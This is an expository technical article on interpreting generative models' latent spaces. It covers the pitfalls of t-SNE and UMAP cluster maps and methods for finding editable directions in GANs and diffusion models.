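t-SNE and UMAP are the usual tools for checking whether thousands of unlabelled codes form groups. Both arrange points on a page so that points close together in the original space stay close. Their maps often show sharply separated clusters, but a cluster may not be a concept the model has learned. Some clusters match real groups, but both methods also exaggerate weak groups and can show structure in pure noise, much as PCA can produce wave patterns from a random walk.

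### How t-SNE places the points

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) describes a method with five steps. Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the original space, $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ on the page, and $n$ is the number of points.

1. Turn distances into neighbour probabilities. The program centres a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on each point and computes the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour:
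$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$
2. Set the widths. The analyst chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have and typically lies between 5 and 50. The program then searches for the $\sigma_i$ at which $2^{H_i}$ equals that number, where $H_i$ is the entropy of point $i$'s probabilities in bits. A point with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. Points in crowded regions get narrower curves.
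3. Make the probabilities symmetric, with $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$. This guarantees every point, however remote, a total probability of at least $1/2n$.
4. Compute matching probabilities on the page, using a curve with heavier tails:
$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}.$$
5. Starting from an initial arrangement, move the points in small steps to lower the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:
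$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The divergence heavily penalizes a map that places close neighbours far apart, because $q_{ij}$ is then small where $p_{ij}$ is large. The penalty for placing unrelated points close together is much smaller, because this only uses up some of the probability available on the map. The method therefore preserves neighbourhoods even when this distorts large distances.

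The heavy tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can. If similarity on the page also followed a bell curve, many weak attractions between moderately distant points would pull everything towards the centre. The heavy-tailed curve lets those points sit farther apart. For example, a similarity of one hundredth of the maximum corresponds to a distance of 2.1 under the bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$ and 9.9 under $1/(1+d^2)$. This also widens the gaps between islands, so the width of a gap is a poor guide to the original distance.

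### What UMAP changes

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*, starts by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours (15 by default). The weight of a link is

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is again the original distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, and the program sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. It then merges the two weights for each pair into $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$.

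On the page, the similarity is $w_{ij} = 1/(1 + a\,d^{2b})$, where $d$ is the distance on the page. With $a = b = 1$ this is t-SNE's curve. UMAP does not rescale the similarities to add up to 1 over all pairs. Instead it lowers

$$\sum_{i \neq j} v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij})\log\frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}}.$$

The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. The program saves time by applying the second part to only a random sample of pairs.

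The axes of a UMAP or t-SNE map, unlike principal components, have no meaning of their own. McInnes and colleagues recommend linear methods such as PCA when interpretable axes are essential.

### Real clusters usually appear

Theorems partly support the case for these maps. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) summarises results from 2018 and 2019 showing that if the original data form round, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE produces a map with matching, well-separated clusters. One of these results covers a broad class of cluster shapes, not only normal distributions.

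The way programs usually run t-SNE partly explains this. They begin with a stage called early exaggeration, which strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, cite a proof that this stage approximately performs spectral clustering, an established way of dividing a neighbour graph into groups, so t-SNE groups the points while it draws them. Coda and colleagues add that when the data are only weakly clustered, the program has to stop this stage early enough to avoid false clusters.

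The theorems guarantee that strong clusters in the data will appear as islands on the map, but they do not justify the inference an analyst wants to make, from islands to strong clusters. t-SNE can also fail to show clear clusters when the data do not meet the theorems' separation conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite work from 2021 that found this in real data sets, even after reasonable tuning.

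### One map for strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues proved that the inference from islands to strong clusters fails. They measure the strength of clusters mainly with the silhouette score. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

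and the score of the data is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means tight clusters far apart, while 0 means almost no separation.

Suppose two clusters have ten points each, with a squared distance of 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 4 between points in different clusters. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, the probability that a point picks a particular member of its own cluster is

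$$\frac{e^{-1}}{9e^{-1} + 10e^{-4}} = 0.105,$$

and the probability for each point in the other cluster is 0.005.

Now add 100 to every squared distance, which gives 101 and 104. The same probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{-101}}{9e^{-101} + 10e^{-104}} = \frac{e^{-100}\,e^{-1}}{e^{-100}\left(9e^{-1} + 10e^{-4}\right)} = 0.105.$$

The factor $e^{-100}$ cancels, so no neighbour probability changes. The perplexity also stays the same, so the program chooses the same widths. Since t-SNE uses nothing else from the original data, it has the same possible maps for both data sets. But the distances are now 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score has fallen to 0.15/10.20, or about 0.015.

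One can build such data by moving each point by $\sqrt{50}$ along its own new direction, perpendicular to all the others. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two points. Adding a larger constant brings the silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. Bergam and colleagues show that even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any positive score below 1. They also built an "impostor" of a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, which has much weaker clusters but a map almost indistinguishable from the original's.

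The impostors still have clusters in one sense, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances. In the example, each point's nine nearest neighbours are still the other members of its cluster. The map correctly shows which points belong together, but it doesn't reliably show how separate the groups are.

This insensitivity can be useful with long codes, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. If two codes each consist of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, the squared distance between them averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of only about 89. Random variation in many dimensions therefore adds a large, nearly constant amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores it. But because t-SNE discards this information, an analyst can't rely on the white space between two islands to call them "completely different concepts."

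UMAP has a similar property. It subtracts the distance to each point's nearest neighbour, so it ignores a constant added to every distance, though a constant added to every squared distance can still affect it. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and their impostor, the clusters moved, but the two maps looked much alike.

### Small changes that rearrange the map

The same cancellation means that nearly identical data can give very different maps. If the constant in the example is 1,000, the squared distances are 1,001 and 1,004. A second data set could use the same two values but divide the twenty points into different clusters. Each squared distance would differ by at most about 0.3% between the two data sets, but their maps could show different clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce can come from data sets with arbitrarily small differences.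 In an experiment with 200 equally distant points, changes of up to about 1% gave strikingly different maps.

Adding a single point can also hide the split between two clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the split disappeared from the map, though PCA still showed it. In high dimensions, a point at the centre is unusually close to all the others. For the random codes of 1,000 numbers, its squared distance to each code is about 1,000, half the squared distance between two codes. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and t-SNE assigns it probability that would otherwise go to points in the same cluster. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shape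 of its clusters considerably.

However extreme an outlier is in the data, t-SNE cannot show it as extreme, because step 3 gives it a minimum total probability that keeps pulling it towards other points. For large data sets, Bergam and colleagues prove that the gap on the map between one point and all the rest can be at most about 3.27 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.27 units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart.

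They found both effects in the language model RoBERTa's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points chosen to sit between clusters could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters intact. Someone looking for unusual inputs in a model's latent space could therefore miss them on such a map, even if they made up a third of the data.

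### How many neighbours a flat map can keep

t-SNE and UMAP give up large distances to protect neighbourhoods, but *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that some errors in the neighbourhoods are usually unavoidable too. Snoeck and colleagues treat the data as a graph that links neighbours, and ask how many dimensions a map needs to place every linked pair closer than some distance $r$ and every unlinked pair at least $\alpha r$ apart. For the overwhelming majority of possible graphs, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if $\alpha$ is below 1, which lets the two ranges of distance overlap. Far more dimensions are needed in ordinary flat space with a single strict threshold ($\alpha = 1$). Snoeck and colleagues cite a 1989 result that almost all graphs of $n$ points then need at least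 $n/15$ dimensions, or 200 for 3,000 points.

The theorem counts every possible graph equally, and most of these look random. Real data may be closer to chains, rings and fully linked groups, which are easy to draw. However, Snoeck and colleagues also prove that the required dimension grows for most graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and for typical graphs with planted clusters. So it is reasonable to expect mistakes in a flat map of a large data set, but the theorem can't be used to work out how many a particular map contains.

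Biologists have measured such mistakes, and disagree about how much they matter. They routinely use maps that place single cells according to the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 cells. The maps also poorly preserved the ranking of distances between cell types, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

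In one of Chari and Pachter's examples, two methods for merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as unmixed. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP maps are counterproductive even for exploring data. To make the point, they built an autoencoder that forces cells into the shape of an elephant, and found that it preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

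Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures. They measured how often a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. With t-SNE and UMAP, the prediction was correct for more than 90% of cells on all three data sets, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for two principal components. The maps kept fewer than 40% of the exact neighbours, but the new neighbours were mostly cells of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured maps that show clusters, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

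Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and shouldn't be used as input for further calculations. They disagree mostly about using the maps for exploration, and the reply makes a good case that the islands are not arbitrary. Lause and colleagues also found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher on the maps than in the original space. They take this as a sign that the original distances measure cluster structure poorly in high dimensions, whereas Bergam and colleagues would call it exaggeration. The cancelled constant can explain both readings, because removing this background reveals the groups but also discards the information about how strong they are.

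A map's reliability also depends on the size of the groups being compared. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measures the share of each point's $k$ nearest neighbours that a map keeps, corrected for chance, for every $k$ from a handful to nearly the whole data set. On embeddings of one million text passages, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods of up to about 150,000 passages better than PCA did, while PCA was better for larger ones. An analyst could use the t-SNE map to see which passages are close to a given one, and the PCA map to compare broad topics. The arrangement of clusters in a t-SNE map can be meaningless. Coda and colleagues generated ten clusters that were all equally far apart, and t-SNE placed some in a ring around the others.

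### Maps that change and maps that don't

Both methods involve random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets, with default settings. They rotated, shifted and rescaled the maps to match as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences, which varied greatly between data sets. On one artificial set of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. Taking the median position of each point across all the aligned runs revealed the clusters actually in the data.

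A map can be stable across runs and still be wrong. Nylund and colleagues also ran UMAP on points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to any one of them, and all showed the same false patches of high and low density. The maps matched because every run fitted the same accidental gaps in the sample. Repeating the run a few times would therefore have made an analyst more confident in a false pattern.

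McInnes and colleagues warned in 2018 that UMAP can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars. They show that UMAP with few neighbours finds structure in points scattered evenly through a cube. The effect tends to shrink with more data.

Changing the data slightly before each run is a better test, because accidental gaps then move while real ones mostly stay. Nylund and colleagues found that adding 1% or 5% random noise reduced the false patterns without much effect on the maps' quality scores. More noise made the maps worse at preserving close neighbours, though often better at showing overall structure. Another option is to draw random subsamples, and McInnes and colleagues found UMAP much more stable than t-SNE when they did this with one large set of cell measurements. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*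 (2026) reports the opposite in one comparison, with distances on the map varying more for UMAP, so choosing one method over the other doesn't replace testing the map.

### Checking one map of a generative model's codes

A UMAP from the brain-cell atlas SEA-AD is a good test case because it shows the codes of a generative model, scVI, which compresses the gene counts of each cell nucleus into a short code. Suppose an analyst sees two islands on this map, made up of two types of inhibitory neuron, Sst and Pvalb, and wants to say that the model has learned the difference between them.

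The most important check is to look for the clusters in the original codes. Han found that Pvalb nuclei made up 1.6% of the ten nearest neighbours of Sst nuclei in scVI's latent space, 2.2% on the UMAP and 9.0% on a map of two principal components. The separation was therefore already in the codes, and UMAP preserved it. The position of the two clusters relative to the major classes of brain cell is less trustworthy, because the UMAP was less faithful to scVI's codes than PCA for neighbourhoods larger than about 16% of the data.

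When the groups have no labels, the analyst can run a clustering algorithm on the codes and check whether the clusters it finds match the islands on the map. Coda and colleagues cluster the original data before making the map, then draw each cluster separately and fit the drawings together without distorting them. The result still depends on the clustering algorithm, since some algorithms return as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain them.

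An expected cluster may also be missing from a map. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, suggest checking the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing the map. For each point, precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall is the share of the other points with its label that it links to. A point with 15 equal links, 12 of them within its own group of 100, has a precision of 12/15, or 0.8, and a recall of 12/99, or about 0.12. If precision is low, the groups are already mixed in the graph, so the problem is in the codes or the settings. If precision and recall are high but the groups overlap on the map, the drawing step caused the overlap.

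Repeated runs should use different random seeds and different subsets of the nuclei. Retraining scVI would also help, since repeating UMAP alone tests only the map, not the codes. The analyst can record how often each pair of nuclei is assigned to the same cluster.

To make a comparison map, the analyst shuffles each latent number separately across the nuclei and maps the shuffled data with the same settings. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each number but destroys the relationships between them. If the clusters are just as sharp in the new map, the original map is weak evidence that the model combines its latent numbers to represent cell types. However, if a single latent number has two separate peaks, one for each cell type, shuffling preserves those peaks and the comparison map will also contain two clusters. The analyst can avoid this problem by using random codes drawn from one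 normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real codes.

Finally, the labels used to check a map should not have helped to make it. If an analyst tries twenty perplexities and keeps the map whose islands best match the cell types, the match is no longer independent evidence. Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose using labels to choose settings, which is reasonable for displaying known groups, but testing a new claim then requires other labels. The same problem arises if the cell types came from clustering the same gene counts. Chari and Pachter's data include better labels from one experiment, in which DNA barcodes recorded which of 96 drug combinations each cell had received, independently of the gene measurements. If islands on a map matched these labels, neither the clustering nor the choice of settings could have produced the match.

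## Tests that move along a direction and watch the output change

A traversal can show what the generator does with codes, which a map of the codes doesn't show. The analyst decodes $z + \alpha n$, where $z$ is a code, $n$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ takes values such as −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. If one property changes steadily while the rest of the picture stays the same, the analyst repeats the test with other codes.

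Choosing the direction is the hard part, because a latent space with 512 dimensions has no obvious candidates. Researchers developed three main approaches around 2020, when GANs were the leading image generators. They have since applied the same approaches to diffusion models, which have replaced GANs in most uses.

### Principal components of sampled codes

PCA on the input codes of a basic GAN finds nothing, because the designer draws them from a distribution that has the same spread in every direction. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, therefore applied PCA further inside the network. StyleGAN, a GAN best known for its faces, first passes $z$ through a small network $M$ to get a second code, $w = M(z)$, which also has 512 numbers. Training shapes the distribution of $w$, so its principal components can reflect something the model has learned. The procedure is short:

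1. Draw many random codes $z$ and compute $w = M(z)$ for each.
2. Run PCA on the $w$ codes to get components $v_1, v_2, \dots$
3. Edit a picture by decoding $w + x v_k$ for several values of $x$.
4. Look at the results and give the component a name.

BigGAN, which generates pictures in many categories, has no second code, so the researchers ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to find the matching directions in the input code.

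In a StyleGAN2 model trained on faces, the first component mostly changed apparent gender, and the second changed gender and head rotation together. In all the models examined, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to layout or viewpoint. In a model trained on cats, the researchers kept the first eight coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same while its appearance changed. When they fixed the coordinates along eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

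StyleGAN passes $w$ to each layer separately, so an analyst can also apply an edit to only some layers. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotated the head with fewer other changes. But this freedom makes it easier to find a clean edit by luck. An 18-layer model has 171 possible ranges of neighbouring layers, which gives 3,420 possible edits for the first 20 components alone. Härkönen and colleagues chose and named the useful ones by hand. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace produced many high-quality edits, but that these could be highly entangled, changing several properties at once. Replacing PCA with ICA improved the quality of the edits and separated the properties better.

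### A boundary between labelled faces

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, started from the property they wanted to change:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and keep their codes.
2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses with a classifier trained on labelled photographs.
3. For each property, take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fit a flat boundary between the codes of the two groups, using 70% of them.
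4. Use the direction perpendicular to the boundary as $n$.

A linear probe can be used to edit images, because its weights give a direction in which to move the latent code. For a GAN called PGGAN, the probes correctly classified more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the 480,000 less clear-cut ones. Moving a code across a probe's boundary changed the property the probe was trained to detect. The researchers also labelled 4,000 faulty pictures by hand and found a "quality" direction that corrected some of the generator's visible mistakes.

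Age, gender and glasses were correlated in the training photographs. They were correlated to nearly the same degree in the generated faces, and their directions overlapped too. Making a woman's face older, for example, also tended to make it look male. Shen and colleagues reduced this effect by removing the overlap. Suppose the age and glasses directions have a dot product of 0.6, so each unit step towards "old" also moves the code 0.6 units towards "glasses". The corrected direction is

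$$n_{\text{age}} - 0.6\,n_{\text{glasses}}.$$

The new direction's dot product is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the glasses direction and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 with the age direction. The edit still makes the face older, though more slowly, and no longer crosses the glasses boundary.

However, the angle between two directions doesn't fully describe how their effects are linked. When Shen and colleagues scored 2,000 PGGAN faces before and after editing, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but raising the age barely changed the glasses score. The angle is the same both ways, so it can't explain this difference. In StyleGAN's $w$ codes, almost all the boundaries were perpendicular, yet age edits could still add glasses.

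The edits also changed properties they were not meant to change. A face-recognition model compared PGGAN faces before and after each edit on a scale from 0 (same identity) to 1. The difference was 0.24 for smiles, 0.55 for glasses and 0.61 for gender.

### Directions trained to be told apart

Both methods depend on someone's knowledge of what to look for, either when labelling the pictures or when naming the components. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, made the search itself automatic. They kept the generator $G$ fixed and trained a set of directions $a_1, \dots, a_K$ together with a second network, the reconstructor:

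1. Draw a code $z$, a direction number $k$ and a step $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
2. Generate two pictures, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon a_k)$.
3. Let the reconstructor guess $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from the two pictures.
4. Adjust the directions and the reconstructor to lower
$$-\log p(k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|,$$
where $p(k)$ is the probability that the reconstructor gave to the correct direction and $\hat\varepsilon$ is its guess at the step.

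If two directions both made a handwritten digit thicker and more slanted, the reconstructor would confuse them, so training makes their effects more distinct. Without the second term, training could find a direction that turns every picture into the same fixed image, because that direction would be very easy to recognise.

Directions that a network can tell apart may mean nothing to a person, so eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at each direction's effect on ten random codes. They counted a direction as interpretable if its effect was consistent and changed a single, easily understood factor. The table gives the average share of directions that met both criteria.

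| Training pictures | Random directions | Axes of the code | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Celebrity photographs | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 19% | 66% | 69% |

The method clearly helped on digits and anime faces. On celebrity photographs, its directions did no better than random ones, although the published examples for that model look convincing. On ImageNet, its directions only slightly outperformed the coordinate axes of BigGAN's latent code.

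The most useful discovery was a BigGAN direction that turned the background white. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the background pixels of generated pictures automatically, then trained a network on these labels to outline the main object in real photographs. The network was competitive with other methods that used a similar amount of labelling. This is better evidence that the direction removes backgrounds than a few good-looking traversals, because the labels would have been useless if the direction had worked on only a few pictures. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applies Voynov and Babenko's method of finding directions to medical images, partly because the method doesn't force the directions to be perpendicular.

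### Straight paths in 512 dimensions

Researchers also test a latent space by moving in a straight line from one picture's code to another's. In many dimensions, codes near the middle of this line are unusually short. The squared length of a code with 512 independent standard normal numbers averages 512, so its length is typically close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. At the midpoint between two such codes, each number is the average of two independent draws and has a variance of 1/2. The midpoint's length is therefore close to $\sqrt{256} = 16$, more than nine standard deviations below the typical length. The generator will almost never have received a code this short during training.

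Spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along an arc:

$$z(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the codes and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Two random codes of this length are nearly perpendicular, so the halfway point is about $0.71z_1 + 0.71z_2$, and its length is again 22.6. If a straight path gives a strange picture halfway but the arc does not, the fault lies in the choice of path. A generator that rescales every code to a fixed length before using it would treat the two midpoints alike.

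Moving a code 8 units along a direction typically increases its length only from 22.6 to about 24. But a code's position along any one direction follows a standard normal distribution, and Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. The charts that Voynov and Babenko showed their assessors extended 8 units either way, so the pictures at the ends show how the generator responds to codes it would almost never receive in normal use. When Shen and colleagues moved codes this far from the boundary, the faces no longer looked like the same person.

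### Distance measured by the change in the picture

Equal steps in a latent space can also have very unequal effects on the output. Wang and Ponce, in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, define the distance between two codes as the difference between the pictures they produce. They measure this difference with a recognition network whose comparisons roughly match human judgements of similarity. For a small step $\delta$,

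$$d^2 \approx \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ depends on the starting code. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the picture changes fastest.

Suppose $H$ has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 in a two-dimensional latent space. A step of 0.1 along the first eigenvector changes the picture by $\sqrt{0.01 \times 100} = 1$. The same step along the second changes it by only 0.01, and a step along the diagonal changes it by about 0.71. A random direction usually has a component along the first eigenvector, so trying random directions would not reveal that the picture barely changes along the second.

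In real GANs, Wang and Ponce found eigenvalues spanning 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, with a few directions producing most of the visible change. In BigGAN, the fastest directions changed the head's orientation, the object's size and how close it appeared, while slower ones changed the background and shading. The fast directions were also similar at different starting codes, which helps explain why a single direction can edit many pictures. Because some directions change the picture much faster than others, comparisons between directions should match the size of the change in the picture as well as the length of the step.

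### The middle layer of a diffusion model

The space to search is less obvious in diffusion models. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) uses the deepest layer of the U-Net, which Kwon and colleagues had named h-space. In the paper's face model, this layer produces 32,768 numbers at each denoising step, arranged in an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. An element of h-space consists of the grids from all the steps.

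Haas and colleagues generated many faces, recorded the grids and ran PCA separately for each step. A direction consists of one component per step, all of the same rank, and an edit adds a multiple of it while the model generates an image. Several principal directions changed pose, smile, gender or age. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and larger random edits quickly degraded the image.

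This shows that not every direction would work. But activations vary little along most random directions in such a large space, so a long random step probably gives them values the network never normally produces. A stricter comparison would use random mixtures of the leading components, which would stay closer to normal activations. If those mixtures gave equally clean edits, the edits would be no reason to single out the individual components as the model's own factors. The main directions were also less interpretable in models trained on churches and bedrooms, which vary more in layout than aligned portraits do.

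PCA mostly found global changes. To find local ones, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian to compute which directions, starting from a single picture's activations, would change the predicted image most. Moving along some of these directions opened the mouth or closed the eyes, and had similar effects on other faces.

They also derived directions from labelled faces by taking the average activation of faces with a property and subtracting the average for faces without it. The table shows how much moving along the glasses direction changed several CLIP scores, before and after they removed its overlap with other directions. CLIP is a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption.

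| Property scored | Original glasses direction | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The original direction changed the age score twice as much as it changed the glasses score. The correction removed most of the effect on age and gender but increased the effect on hats. The scores for different properties use different captions, so comparisons between rows are rough.

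Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, adapted Voynov and Babenko's method to the same space. In their first attempt, on handwritten digits, the method learned to turn every picture into a fixed, meaningless pattern. The designer of a GAN knows how its codes are distributed and can keep edits within a normal range, but nobody knows the distribution of h-space activations in advance. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by adding a discriminator that penalised edited pictures for looking different from ordinary outputs.

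### Directions named by prompts

With PCA and the learned directions, a person still has to work out what each direction does. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) starts from text instead. It gives Stable Diffusion a prompt and records the h-space activation, using an add-on that lets the model predict the finished picture in one step. The prompt labels the activation, and subtracting one labelled activation from another gives a direction.

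To study gender associations, the researchers compared the activation for a neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", with those for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor". They took the neutral prompt's cosine distance to the female version and subtracted its distance to the male version, so a positive result means the neutral prompt is closer to "male". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the difference was 0.0470 for pilots and −0.0003 for teachers. When they generated pictures from the neutral prompts, CLIP classified 1.7% of the pilots and 58.3% of the teachers as female.

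Across ten professions, the measure matched the generated pictures well but not perfectly. Doctors were slightly closer to "male" than chefs were (0.0170 versus 0.0138), yet 45% of the generated doctors looked female, compared with 11.7% of the chefs. The two activations may also differ in more than gender. If the prompt "a female doctor" consistently produces a younger face or a different background, the comparison includes those traits too, and Zeng and colleagues count them as associations the model has learned. An activation named after its prompt can therefore contain more than the name describes.

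The method can also reveal associations that nobody thought to test. Zeng and colleagues recorded activations for captions from a set of 24,700 food pictures, grouped them automatically and had a language model describe the groups. One group had little in common except square plates, and another contained rectangular plates. Adding the square-plate group's average activation to new generations produced pictures with square plates. This is evidence that the activation affects the output, which a t-SNE map of the groups could not provide, though Zeng and colleagues show the effect only on selected examples.

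### Nearly parallel class codes in diffusion transformers

SCALEX relies on the narrow middle layer of a U-Net, but many newer diffusion models use transformers, which have no such layer. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the list of 1,152 numbers that specifies what such a model should draw. For ImageNet models, this list is the sum of a vector for the requested category and a vector for the current denoising step. Every layer uses it to rescale and shift its activations.

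In three of the six ImageNet models tested, the average cosine similarity between the lists for different categories was above 0.99. In the other three, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.985. Much of this similarity comes from the step vector, which all categories share, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model has trouble telling them apart. Suppose two category vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to a step vector of length 10. Adding the step vector to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 100/101, or 0.99, but doesn't change the difference between them. When Pham and colleagues compared the category vectors alone, the averages fell to between 0.52 and 0.85. But in two versions of Stable Diffusion 3, which takes text prompts, the similarity stayed above 0.99 even without the step vector.

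They then set some of the 1,152 numbers to zero throughout generation in a model called REPA. The inception score in the table is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many categories.

| Numbers set to zero | Generation FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 176 |
| 448 smallest (39%) | 7.21 | 172 |
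| 762 smallest (66%) | 9.22 | 125 |
| 1,110 smallest (96%) | 56.2 | 20 |
| 8 largest (0.7%) | 524 | 2 |

Pham and colleagues describe quality as largely unaffected with up to 66% of the numbers removed. That is generous, since the inception score fell by 29%, but removing 39% clearly did little harm. They also found that most of the variation between categories lies in 15 to 20 of the largest numbers. Keeping the 42 largest was still not enough to produce good pictures, so many of the smaller numbers must matter together. The collapse after removing the eight largest is harder to interpret, because some of them may encode the current denoising step, and losing that information could ruin pictures of any category.

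### No single layer settles the picture

Schaerf argues that newer image models no longer have one compact space that determines the output. People expect four things of a latent space: typical points should decode to sensible pictures, small moves should make small changes, points between two pictures should decode to mixtures of them, and the code should strongly affect the result. GANs and VAEs often nearly meet all four. In a diffusion model, almost any random starting noise gives a sensible picture, but a small change to the noise can abruptly give a very different one. The encoded prompt strongly affects the picture, but at the midpoint between the encoded prompts for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse, the model produced the interior of a room.

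Schaerf then generated two pictures in parallel and copied one layer's activations from the second into the first at every denoising step, repeating this for each layer. Some layers mainly changed the picture's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details. No single layer carried over the whole picture. The most important layers were late in the encoder half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, but in the middle and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL. Layers in transformer models such as Flux were specialised in a similar way.

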